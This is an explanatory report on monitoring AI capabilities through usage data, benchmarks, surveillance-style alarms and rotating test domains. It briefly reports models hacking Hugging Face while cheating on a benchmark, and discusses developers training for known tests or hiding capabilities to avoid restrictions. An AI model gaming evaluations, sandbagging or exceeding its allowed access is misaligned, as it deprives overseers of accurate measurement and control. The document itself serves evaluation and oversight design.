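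Repeat use after a failure may be the most revealing measure. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI to reconcile their accounts in March and it fails. If 300 of them try again in September and keep using it for the task, AI has probably become good enough at it to be useful to them. Neither Anthropic's main reports nor OpenAI's Signals appears to include such a figure. Measuring this would require linking each person's conversations over months, which is more intrusive than counting topics, and would still miss people who gave up after the first failure. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its comparison of new and experienced users, because it doesn't observe people who have stopped using Claude.

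### Do usage and benchmarks move together?

No study seems to compare growth in usage with growth in benchmark scores domain by domain. Anthropic's finding on task length comes close, but it shows that longer tasks are harder in both kinds of data, not that the two improve at the same pace.

Anthropic's June report compares usage with two other measures of what AI can do in each occupation. One is a theoretical estimate of the share of tasks a language model could do. The other is a survey in which about 9,700 Claude users estimated the share of their own work that AI could do alone. Their estimates were higher in occupations where Claude did more of the tasks, which suggests that usage reflects differences in capability. But users generally reported that AI could do more than the usage data showed.

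The survey is less helpful for identifying which domain is advancing fastest. People in heavily exposed occupations expected about the same increase over the next year as people in less exposed ones. They may be right that progress will be even, or they may have no good way of predicting where it will be fastest. The respondents were also far from typical of US workers, since about 30% were in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US jobs.

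### What the records leave out

Usage usually lags behind capability because people need time to discover what AI can do, get permission to use it and reorganise their work. Johnston and colleagues measured how far Codex had replaced ChatGPT by June 2026, using Codex's share of all the text the two products generated.

| Users | Codex's share of output |
|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 99.8% |
| Business and other organisational accounts | 63.3% |
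| Individual accounts | 16.5% |

Outside organisations used Codex in June 2026 much as OpenAI's own staff had in the second half of 2025, which suggests a lag of six months to a year. Within OpenAI, legal and recruiting staff generated almost none of their AI output with Codex in January, about 20% in early April and about 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, so the increase was partly due to a change in habits.

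AI use by AI companies' own employees could give outsiders an early warning of which domains are advancing. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may be a leading indicator for other employers. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. But employees at AI companies know AI unusually well, and OpenAI's employees have no limits on how much they can use it. Their use shows what is possible under ideal conditions, mostly in the kinds of work an AI company does, and would reveal little about nursing or farming.

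Each company's data also cover only its own users. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, several times the share of technical help on ChatGPT. The categories aren't identical, but the gap is large enough that the two services clearly attract different uses. Independently collected data differ again. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) analysed about 789,000 public chatbot conversations and found less educational use than Anthropic had, and more use for protective services such as policing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, in *How people use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Using the same topics as OpenAI's study, they found more writing and information-seeking and less technical help than OpenAI did.

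Some AI use is missing from all of these datasets. Signals leaves out people who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations. When people run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) on their own computers, no company can track what they do, which gives someone planning a crime a good reason to choose such a model.

Rare uses disappear from published data even when the company has a record of them. In the first release of Signals, OpenAI rounded shares to three decimal places, so a separate category for a use in fewer than 1 in 2,000 messages would have shown zero. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, such a category could have included more than a million messages a day. OpenAI also added random noise to protect privacy and merged rare work activities into "Other". These measures sensibly protect ordinary users, but they make published shares useless for detecting a few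 people trying to build a weapon. Companies have to look for such people separately, and a monitor concerned about them needs direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Finding domains that nobody listed

Despite these limits, usage data can include tasks that benchmark makers did not think to test. If thousands of people start using AI to mediate disputes with their neighbours, the data will include those conversations even if no researcher has yet listed mediation as a domain to monitor.

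Usage data can easily lose this advantage when a classifier sorts conversations into a fixed set of categories, as it usually does. Mediation, for example, might end up under "writing" or "practical guidance". O*NET is much more detailed, but it describes jobs people already do. Almost all the O*NET tasks in Anthropic's February 2026 sample had appeared in earlier samples, which could mean either that people had found few new uses for Claude or that the list didn't include the new uses they had found.

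Alongside its O*NET classification, Anthropic groups similar requests without a fixed list, and the resulting clusters can be as specific as writing haikus or checking sports scores. In its March report, it also identified two kinds of automated API work whose shares had at least doubled in three months: sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and monitoring markets and proposing trades. Three months is too short to establish a trend, and a few large customers could have caused the increase. But a monitor that had no test of sales work would have had a good reason to write one.

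Clusters could also have given some warning of the AI-assisted rebuilding of video games. Anthropic's June report lists gaming among the kinds of Claude Code work that grow most at weekends. Many of the people doing this work were probably making new games, but someone who looked more closely might have found hobbyists rebuilding old ones. ChatGPT's published figures would have been less useful because they exclude Codex.

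The clusters may change between releases. A new cluster called "mediating disputes" could contain requests that the previous release had put under "relationship advice". The company can apply the new categories to an old sample to see whether the number of these requests has grown. It can do the same with requests in "Other". Both checks require the company to keep old conversations, which may conflict with its promises to delete them.

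After a cluster passes this check, the monitor still needs to test this year's and last year's models on the task. If capability hasn't improved, usage probably grew because of price, convenience or new users, and the monitor can leave the domain on its light-coverage list.

### Getting access without reading people's messages

Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of their data under open licences, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. But outsiders get only totals, so they can't reclassify the original conversations. The companies also decide when to publish. In November 2026, the main page of Anthropic's Economic Index still showed data from June.

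Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel in the United States, covering July 2025 to June 2026. Researchers with such a panel can change how they categorise conversations at any time and, with consent, follow the same people over time, so they could measure repeat use after a failure. However, people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't, and they are unlikely to share anything incriminating. A panel of this size would also contain very few people in most specialised occupations.

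A monitor could instead ask the companies to query their own usage data. It might send a description of "mediating disputes" and ask for the number of matching conversations each quarter, their success rate, and the share from users who joined more than a year ago. The company's classifier would sort the conversations, so nobody would have to read them, and the company could withhold any result that came from too few accounts. If several companies answered the same question using the same description, the monitor could also see whether the use of AI for mediation had grown overall or people had only moved from one company to another.

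## Sentinel and syndromic surveillance as models

Public health agencies also have to notice changes nobody predicted, and they can't afford to test everyone. Two of their methods could be useful for monitoring AI. Sentinel surveillance collects good data from a few chosen sites. Syndromic surveillance looks for early signs of an outbreak, such as a rise in cough medicine sales, before doctors diagnose anything.

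### Clinics that report flu-like illness

The main sentinel system for influenza in the United States is ILINet, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, participating clinics report how many patients they saw and how many had a flu-like illness. West Virginia OEPS's *ILINet Workfolder with Instructions on Reporting in ILINet* defines flu-like illness as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat, so clinics can report cases without waiting for laboratory tests. CDC tracks these cases as a share of all visits so that a rise in total visits isn't mistaken for an epidemic.

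The clinics take part voluntarily. New Hampshire DHHS's *Influenza-Like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet)* invites providers in family medicine, internal medicine, paediatrics, emergency medicine and student health. According to CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*, more than 3,500 providers had enrolled, and about 2,200 of them reported in a typical week. Volunteers aren't a random sample, so health agencies have to check which places and patients the clinics cover. Geographic coverage matters most for catching outbreaks, since an outbreak may start in a town with no participating clinic.

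*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that ILINet's figures arrive one to two weeks late. New York City analyses its emergency department records every day, with a delay of about one day.

### Signs that come before a diagnosis

Someone with a stomach infection might buy medicine on Monday, see a doctor on Thursday and get a laboratory result the following week. Syndromic surveillance uses data available before the laboratory result. CDC's 2004 *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues) lists emergency patients' complaints, drug sales, school absences and laboratory test orders as examples.

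Detecting an outbreak even a few days earlier can prevent many illnesses. In 1993, a parasite in Milwaukee's water made an estimated 403,000 people ill. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that earlier detection could have prevented up to 85% of these cases.

*Syndromic Surveillance* (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026) found that many studies reported a lead of 2 to 14 days over laboratory reporting, but it describes the evidence as mixed. A French system based on medicine sales detected seasonal stomach epidemics 2.25 weeks before family doctors' reports did, with no false alarms. A Canadian study found no clear link between sales and stomach outbreaks, most of which occurred in care institutions that the sales data left out. Promotions and stockpiling can also raise sales when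 nobody is ill.

Performance in simulations can be misleading too. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* compares studies by sensitivity, the percentage of outbreaks a system detects. Sensitivity was below 50% in the studies of past outbreaks that reported it, but above 70% in simulations.

### How health agencies evaluate a system

Buehler and colleagues recommend measuring the delay from people's first exposure to a disease until health officials intervene, and recording the steps in between. For AI, the equivalent might start when a laboratory first has a capability. Later steps would be the model's release, the first visible effects, the publication of data on them, an alarm, a direct test and a decision. This breakdown shows where a monitor could save time. If nobody looks at the data for three months, for example, collecting them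 daily won't help much.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires knowing about the outbreaks that the system missed. Buehler and colleagues suggest comparing two independent systems. Suppose that over several years an AI monitor's tests detect 12 important jumps in capability and its syndromic signals detect eight, six of which the tests also detected. The tests caught six of those eight jumps, or 75%. If they caught 75% of all jumps, there were 16 in total, and both systems missed two. This total will be too low if both systems tend to miss the same kinds of jump, such as those in abilities that people use secretly.

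Buehler and colleagues also want agencies to record how they discovered every known outbreak. An AI monitor could keep a similar log of how it learned about new capabilities. If it had learned about most of them from the news, it would know that its indicators weren't giving much warning.

### The CUSUM alarm

An outbreak may begin with several slightly high weeks, none of which is remarkable alone. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses. Each week's excess z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its normal level. The new total S is:

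S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the total never falls below zero, so a quiet month can't hide a later rise. If the alarm goes off above 4, four moderately high weeks are enough:

| Week | Excess (z) | Excess minus 0.5 | Running total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.3 (alarm) |

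A simpler alarm that goes off only when a single week is three standard deviations from normal would not have gone off. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares this rule with a CUSUM that has a threshold of 5 and detects falls as well as rises. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, the CUSUM takes about 10 measurements to detect it and the simpler rule takes about 44. For a shift of three standard deviations, the simpler rule is slightly faster, so people often use both.

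The amount subtracted is usually half the shift the user wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. With a threshold of 4 and an alarm only for rises, as in the table, detecting that shift takes about eight weeks on average, and a false alarm occurs about once every six and a half years.

### Why most alarms can be false

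False alarms add up when an agency tracks many indicators, even if each indicator produces only one in six and a half years. The UK's syndromic surveillance service has more than 140 indicators. If it ran this alarm on all of them every week, it could expect a false alarm every two or three weeks.

Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose a real event is under way in 1% of weeks. The alarm goes off in 90% of those weeks (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 97% of ordinary weeks (its specificity). Over 10,000 weeks, the results would be:

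| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a real event (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Ordinary weeks (9,900) | 297 | 9,603 |

Only 90 of the 387 alarms, or about 23%, are real. This percentage is called the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common real events are. If real events occurred in 10% of weeks, 77% of alarms would be real. Buehler and colleagues warn that the figure will stay near zero for bioterrorist attacks, which are extremely rare.

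A second test makes alarms much more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 90% of the alarms it confirms will be real, although the two tests together will catch only 81% of events. An AI monitor should therefore treat a syndromic alarm as a reason to test a capability directly, and budget for tests that find nothing. After testing, it can apply its rule for promoting a domain to full tracking.

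### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of syndromic surveillance. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate flu activity from web searches, with a delay of about one day. To build it, Google tested the 50 million most common searches against several years of CDC data and kept the 45 that matched best.

Olson and colleagues found that the original version of Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. At that wave's national peak, 2.7% of visits to ILINet's clinics were for flu-like illness, but Google's estimate was 1.5%, too low to count as an epidemic. Google revised the model in September 2009, using data from the pandemic. In the 2012/13 season, the revised model put the peak at 10.6% of visits, but the true figure was 6.1%.

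Google had fitted the original model to winter flu, but the pandemic arrived in spring. The model may have relied on searches that are common in winter as much as on searches people make when they have flu. Google also had 50 million searches to choose from, so some were bound to match the flu data by chance. Later changes to Google's search engine, such as suggesting related searches, may have altered what people typed.

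The correlation between Google's estimates and CDC's figures gave little warning of the second failure. In 2012/13, Google's estimates were far too high, but they still explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in CDC's figures because both rose and fell together. *The Parable of Google Flu* argues that the large errors were mostly avoidable. CDC's own figures, even when three weeks old, estimated current flu better than Google's model did.

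AI monitors could easily make the same mistakes. A monitor with ten quarters of benchmark scores could search thousands of categories of usage data and find many that had risen along with the scores. Most would not help predict the next jump. Before relying on a signal, a monitor should choose it for a stated reason, test it on data not used to choose it, and check that it predicts better than a simple projection from the latest test results.

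### Choosing sentinel domains for AI

A sentinel domain would be one that a monitor measures often and well because changes there tend to come before changes elsewhere. This requirement is stricter than CDC's for the clinics in ILINet, since flu doesn't have to reach those clinics first.

Long autonomous work in software is a plausible sentinel domain. The early MirrorCode results, in which AI rebuilt whole programs, came out six months before AI-assisted work led the game-decompilation site decomp.dev to close. Learning from experience is another candidate, because an AI that learned well on the job could improve in many domains at once. But neither has a record of giving early warning of several jumps in capability.

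A monitor could look for such a record by listing past jumps and checking which domains moved first. With few jumps, a domain could easily seem to lead by luck. If there were 20 domains and three past jumps, and the order in which domains moved was random each time, there would still be a 29% chance that at least one domain was among the first five every time.

Frequent testing helps most with large jumps, because spreading a fixed number of tasks over more tests makes each result less precise. Suppose a monitor can run 600 pass-or-fail tasks a year in a domain where AI passes about half. Running them all at once estimates the pass rate with a typical error of about 2 percentage points, while running 50 a month gives monthly estimates with a typical error of about 7 points.

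| Size of a lasting jump | Average delay with 50 tasks a month and a CUSUM alarm | Average wait for a yearly test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | About 8 months | 6 months |
| 20 points | 2 to 3 months | 6 months |

The monthly tests are clearly better for early warning, because large jumps matter most, but the yearly test records slow progress more accurately. Monthly testing works only if the tasks are cheap to run and need little human grading, which rules out persuasion and most robotics as sentinel domains for now.

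### Software flaws as a syndromic signal

AI's syndromic signals would be side effects that appear without anyone running a test. Sources include usage data from AI products and public records of software flaws, called CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

*The Epoch Brief* reports that Luke Emberson, a researcher at Epoch AI, found that 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, disclosed about 1,500 high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities (CVEs) in June 2026. This was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find such vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI (2026) later raised June's figure to about 1,550 and the earlier record from roughly 440 to 490. July's total was about 2,500.

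Better AI almost certainly explains part of the rise, but people were also searching much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI had started programmes to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. A large campaign with an older model would also have raised the count. There may also be more flaws to find, since AI now writes so much software.

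eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that most of these, 1,587, were real flaws, but only 1,094 were high or critical. A monitor that counted the model's own ratings would have overstated the number of serious flaws by about 60%.

The CUSUM alarm can be tried on these data. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly counts for all organisations that report CVEs, which are much higher than those for the 21. Here each month's excess is measured against the average and standard deviation of the previous calendar year, and the total starts from zero each January. (The running totals use unrounded figures.)

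| Month | High and critical CVEs | Excess | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1,207 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | 1,220 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| March 2024 | 1,411 | 3.9 | 7.3 (alarm) |
| January 2026 | 2,035 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| February 2026 | 1,905 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 5.0 | 6.1 (alarm) |

Changes in record-keeping probably explain much of the 2024 alarm. Between December 2023 and January 2024, the number of new CVEs without a severity rating fell from 802 to 6, while the total number of CVEs hardly changed. Flaws that would previously have had no rating were now counted as high or critical. In February, the Linux project also gained the power to issue its own CVEs and began doing so for thousands of bug fixes. A monitor using only the count could not have distinguished this alarm from the one in 2026.

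The same method gives no alarm in 2025. The 2026 alarm would have come at the start of April, about a week before Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. Anthropic and its partners were already using the model, which Epoch AI thinks may have raised March's count. The table uses today's corrected records, so a monitor at the time might have seen a smaller rise.

The signal would have been news only to outsiders, since Anthropic already knew what its model could do. But outsiders need such signals most, because they can't test unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) came out on 2 July, three months after the signal would have appeared.

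### Scientific papers as a syndromic signal

The number of papers that researchers submit to arXiv, a website where they share work before peer review, is a vaguer signal. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), monthly submissions took eight years to roughly double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and two more years to roughly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026.

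Boboris says that AI tools are helping drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. Growth in the number of researchers can't be the whole explanation, because submissions per author have also risen sharply at open repositories. But part of the increase comes from papers about AI, rather than papers that AI made easier to write. Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years.

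A monitor could tell these explanations apart by looking at fields that have little to do with AI. If submissions per author rose just as fast in astronomy, interest in AI as a subject would be a poor explanation. Even then, the count wouldn't show whether AI had got better at doing research or only at writing it up. A sample of papers, graded by experts who didn't know the year, would be better evidence of that.

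The signal also became harder to read once people responded to it. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted that large collaborations would get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. If the limit does eventually reduce submissions, an analyst who didn't know about it could conclude that AI's effect on research was fading.

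### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

Flu has a case definition that thousands of clinics can apply consistently, and laboratories can confirm the virus. A new AI capability may have neither a definition nor a test. If a syndromic signal suggested that AI had become good at mediating disputes, someone would have to define good mediation before testing for it.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Buehler and colleagues treat confirming an outbreak as a judgement that depends partly on its severity and on what officials can do about it. Health agencies also face diseases that aren't on their lists. Doctors in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, before anyone had named the virus. They could recognise a problem without knowing its cause, and an AI monitor can do the same.

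Some signs are so unusual that a single case justifies an investigation. Health officials investigate every case of sudden limp paralysis because it may be polio. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had used at least three previously unknown flaws to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. A monitor can decide to investigate an event like this without a CUSUM, but it needs a way to hear about the event.

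Flu is easier to monitor than AI capabilities because epidemics recur and then subside. Flu returns most winters, so Olson and colleagues could check Google's model against ten seasons. A jump in a particular AI capability may happen only once, which leaves no earlier jumps to calibrate the alarm with. AI capabilities also usually persist after a jump, whereas flu cases fall after an epidemic. A CUSUM alarm with an old baseline would therefore keep sounding, so monitors have to set a new baseline after each confirmed jump and may miss a second jump while they collect the data.

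Sentinel clinics are informative about other clinics because flu spreads between people. A sentinel domain is informative about other domains only if the same improvement in AI helps with both. If one underlying ability drives most progress, monitoring a few sentinel domains could reveal change almost anywhere, but this won't work if developers improve each ability separately.

Finally, AI developers, unlike viruses, can know that they are being tracked. A developer that knew which domains were sentinels could train its models on similar tasks, which would raise the scores without any wider improvement. It could also neglect a domain where a high score would bring unwelcome attention. Keeping the sentinel tasks private makes it harder to train for them. Public side effects are harder to fake across a whole industry, but a developer can still influence them, for example by choosing when to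 disclose the software flaws its models have found. A monitor that sees a sudden rise in disclosures should check when the flaws were found, because CVE records give only the date of publication.

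## Random and rotating selection of domains

Even if a monitor keeps its questions private, developers can train for the domains on its list. The monitor can discourage this by choosing some of its domains at random or changing them from round to round, but that makes trends harder to follow.

### Why a fixed list changes what it measures

Suppose a monitor's published list includes contract law but not family law. A developer can buy thousands of contract-law exercises, train a model on them and get a better score without breaking any rule. The model has improved at contract law, but anyone who reads the score as a measure of general legal ability will overestimate how well it handles a custody dispute.

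Schools have the same problem, which *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) calls reallocation. Teachers move lesson time to the topics on the test, so pupils' results on those topics may be accurate but no longer represent the whole subject. Coaching instead exploits incidental features of the questions. For example, one preparation book told pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, since questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers.

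Training on the tested task differs from training on leaked questions. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out that training on the tested task is hard to detect and that benchmark rules often don't forbid it.

Public and private tests can give quite different results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro model looked about two months behind the leading US models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the lag at about eight months, using nine benchmarks, two of them non-public. Across 17 benchmarks, *how far behind are open models* found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Training towards known tests would explain both results, but there are other possible causes. DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited it, and open models may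 run slightly worse on the outside hosting services that testers use to keep their questions private.

### The evaluation game

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models the problem as a game between an evaluator, who wants AI to be good at everything that matters to society, and a developer, who wants a high score. Each side knows about some of the F possible tasks, and there may be some that neither knows about. Every task has a social relevance, μ, which is its share of what people need from AI.

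The evaluator first publishes a scoring rule and a method for selecting tasks. After the developer chooses its model, the evaluator selects the tasks and posts the score.

A developer gains nothing from being good at tasks outside a fixed selection. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed selection can guarantee the best result for society. Their proof adds a missing task important enough that ignoring it harms society, so it describes a worst case. The loss may be much smaller if training for the listed tasks also helps with unlisted ones. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a similar model, where effort follows the published weights but a test item with no weight still improves if the same training helps it.

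Suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from those it knows. The developer's best choice is the model with the highest average score over all the tasks the developer thinks might come up, weighted by the probability π it assigns to each. If the developer expects tasks that the evaluator has never thought of, it will prepare for those too.

The result for society depends on how close the developer's beliefs are to social relevance:

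loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π)

The loss is how far the developer's model falls short of the best one for society, and B is the largest possible difference between two models on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. For example, suppose four domains each have a relevance of 25%, but the developer gives them weights of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. TV is then 10%, and the loss is at most 0.4B.

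A small change to the proof halves this limit. Let h be the socially best model's lead over the developer's model on each task, which lies between −B and B. The loss is the average of h weighted by μ. The average weighted by π is at most zero, because the developer chose the model that does best under those weights. The two averages differ by at most 2B × TV, so the loss is also at most 2B × TV.

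### What repeated testing gives away

Each round of testing shows the developer which tasks the evaluator actually uses. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer knows every task, starts with accurate beliefs about relevance and updates them after each round. Once it has seen m tasks, it gives a weight of m/(m + F) to what it has seen and the rest to its original beliefs. The limit on the loss becomes:

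loss ≤ 4Bm/(m + F)

With 200 possible tasks and 10 revealed per round, m is 50 after five rounds, and the limit is 4B × 50/250 = 0.8B. After seven rounds it passes B. The loss can never exceed B, so from then on the formula guarantees nothing. (The tighter version gives 0.4B after five rounds and remains informative until round 20.)

Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. The variance of a score falls roughly as one over the number of tasks drawn, so the typical error falls as one over its square root. This table assumes that a model's results on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points:

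| Tasks drawn per round | Typical error in a score | Limit on the loss after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 0.10B |
| 4 | 15 points | 0.36B |
| 10 | 9.5 points | 0.80B |
| 25 | 6 points | No useful limit |

Testing a single task per round is best for incentives but nearly useless as a measurement. Noise can also weaken the incentives of a developer that dislikes risk. Haupt and colleagues therefore give noisy items less weight, while Truong and colleagues assume that the developer cares only about its average score.

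Truong and colleagues tested their ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depended on each of eight underlying skills, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only 90 of these tasks, which used four of the skills. The simulated developer had a limited amount of ability to divide among all eight.

Rotating through the same pool of tasks is not enough. Publishing more of the 90 tasks didn't solve the problem, because they all used the same four skills. Random selection came close to the best possible result, but only when the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own to train on. When the evaluator never changed its selection, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator shifted 10% or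 20% of its testing each round towards neglected tasks, the loss peaked and then fell.

Random selection works here partly because the developer is misled into preparing for tasks that the evaluator doesn't have. A real developer might realize this quickly. If all 400 tasks were equally likely, the first four draws would all come from the evaluator's 90 only about once in 400 times, so four tasks that all used the same few skills would make the developer suspicious. The leakage formula assumes that the developer learns about each task separately, so it may greatly underestimate how fast a developer could spot such a pattern.

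### How far this applies to monitoring

The evaluator in this game wants to encourage broad progress, whereas a monitor mainly wants to detect change and would prefer no progress at all in some abilities. For example, if developers got credit for high scores on randomly chosen pathogen design tasks, the random selection would encourage them to improve at pathogen design in general.

If high scores bring restrictions, the developer has an incentive to score low on whatever it expects the monitor to test. It can do this by making the model less capable or by hiding what the model can do. Unpredictable tasks make hiding harder, but the monitor should still test domains with good threat models in every round rather than leave them to a random draw.

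In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) argues that schools need separate tests for measuring pupils and for rewarding teachers. An AI monitor can do something similar by leaving the ranking of companies to others. If it published only the best score in each domain, without naming the model, developers would have less reason to train for its tests.

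Rotation also makes results harder to compare over time. Neal explains that two entirely new tests can't show whether pupils have improved, because a rise in scores could equally mean the second test was easier. Repeating some questions solves this but encourages teachers to drill pupils on them. Koretz and Béguin warn that such drilling can distort the whole scale, since the repeated questions connect one year's scores to the next.

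AI monitors can avoid this problem by rerunning older models, which a school can't do with last year's pupils. This works as long as developers keep those models available, so it makes sense to include a few open-weight models as permanent reference points. Their weights are fixed, so nobody can train the reference copies for the new tasks.

### Secret tests and outside checks

When tasks are private, outsiders have to trust the organisation that runs the test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that it is harder to tell why a score changed without access to the tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends keeping current questions secret while publishing how the organisation writes them, chooses its graders and retires old questions.

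*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisers publish a hash of each question before a test. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. The organisers would later reveal a random sample of the questions for outsiders to check against the hashes. This would show whether anyone had changed the questions after seeing the results, but not whether the questions were good. The organisers would also replace a fixed share of the questions every round.

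Questions can also leak during the test. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that testing a proprietary model through its developer's API shows the developer every question. The paper proposes special hardware and encryption that would hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. Until such systems are in general use, a monitor should assume that the developer may have seen any question sent through the API.

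A private test may also measure something slightly different from the public one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies compete on 13 benchmarks. Making all the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on ten of them but widened it on three. The private version of a clinical benchmark, for instance, gave less weight to knowledge and more to reasoning, which the simulated models were better at, so scores rose without any benefit to users. Dave and colleagues chose these weights themselves, so the result illustrates a possible problem rather than predicting one. A monitor can guard against it by using the same mix of skills in its public and private tasks.

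Chen and colleagues favour training every model on the same task data before testing it, a remedy that doesn't depend on secrecy. In their example, every model was trained for 3,000 steps, after which a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. Training on shared data makes comparisons on a known task fairer, but it requires permission to train each model and provides no information about unlisted domains.

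### A fixed core and a rotating sample

Health surveys already combine fixed and changing questions. CDC's *BRFSS Questionnaires* describes a US survey with a fixed core of questions that every state asks, two sets that alternate from year to year, and up to five questions on emerging issues. The questions on emerging issues stay for one year, and CDC then assesses whether they are worth using again.

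Suppose an AI monitor has a list of 20 domains and can test eight per round. It keeps four as a fixed core, including those with the best threat models, and draws four at random from the other 16. In any one round, it still has a 60% chance of missing the domain where progress is fastest.

Random selection helps more over several rounds, because AI usually keeps an ability once it has it, so a later test can still detect it. With eight fixed domains, the monitor would never test the other 12. With random draws, each of the 16 domains outside the core has a 58% chance of at least one test within three rounds and a 76% chance within five. Drawing without repeats would guarantee a test within four rounds, but developers could work out which domains would be tested last. Quarterly rounds would shorten the wait, if the monitor had the resources to run them.

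The fixed core can show trends in its own four domains. The rotating sample can estimate the average change across the other 16, as long as the monitor runs both last year's and this year's best models on the new tasks. If the yearly gains in those domains have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate has a typical error of about 4 points, plus any error from using few tasks. The sample can't show a trend for each domain, since most will have only occasional results.

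To estimate the average gain across all 20 domains, the monitor has to weight the core by the 4 domains it represents and the rotating sample by the other 16, as in stratified sampling. If the core gains an average of 15 points and the rotating sample gains 5, the estimated overall gain is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 points. An unweighted average of the eight tested domains would give 10.

The monitor also needs some fresh, private tasks within the core domains. Koretz and Béguin suggest putting such "audit" questions inside the regular test and changing them over time. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports three trials in school mathematics, where the audit questions worked as expected in many cases. For an AI monitor, comparing the gains on three kinds of task would help explain a rise in the core (the numbers are hypothetical):

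| Gain on published core tasks | Gain on fresh core tasks | Gain in rotating domains | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 13 | AI is improving broadly |
| 15 | 14 | 5 | AI is improving faster in the core domains, perhaps because they are on the list |
| 15 | 6 | 5 | Developers have trained for the published tasks |

The biggest practical obstacle is building enough tests. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers were producing hundreds a year. A rotating sample needs a usable test for every domain that could be selected, so most tests will have to be small.

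The monitor can hold the random draw in public. After developers have released their models, it can choose the domains with a public random number, such as a lottery result, so that anyone can check the selection. This check requires publishing the list of eligible domains, which also tells developers which domains will never be drawn. The monitor can therefore keep one extra place in each round for a domain that isn't on the list, chosen from incident reports, user complaints or unexpected patterns in usage data.
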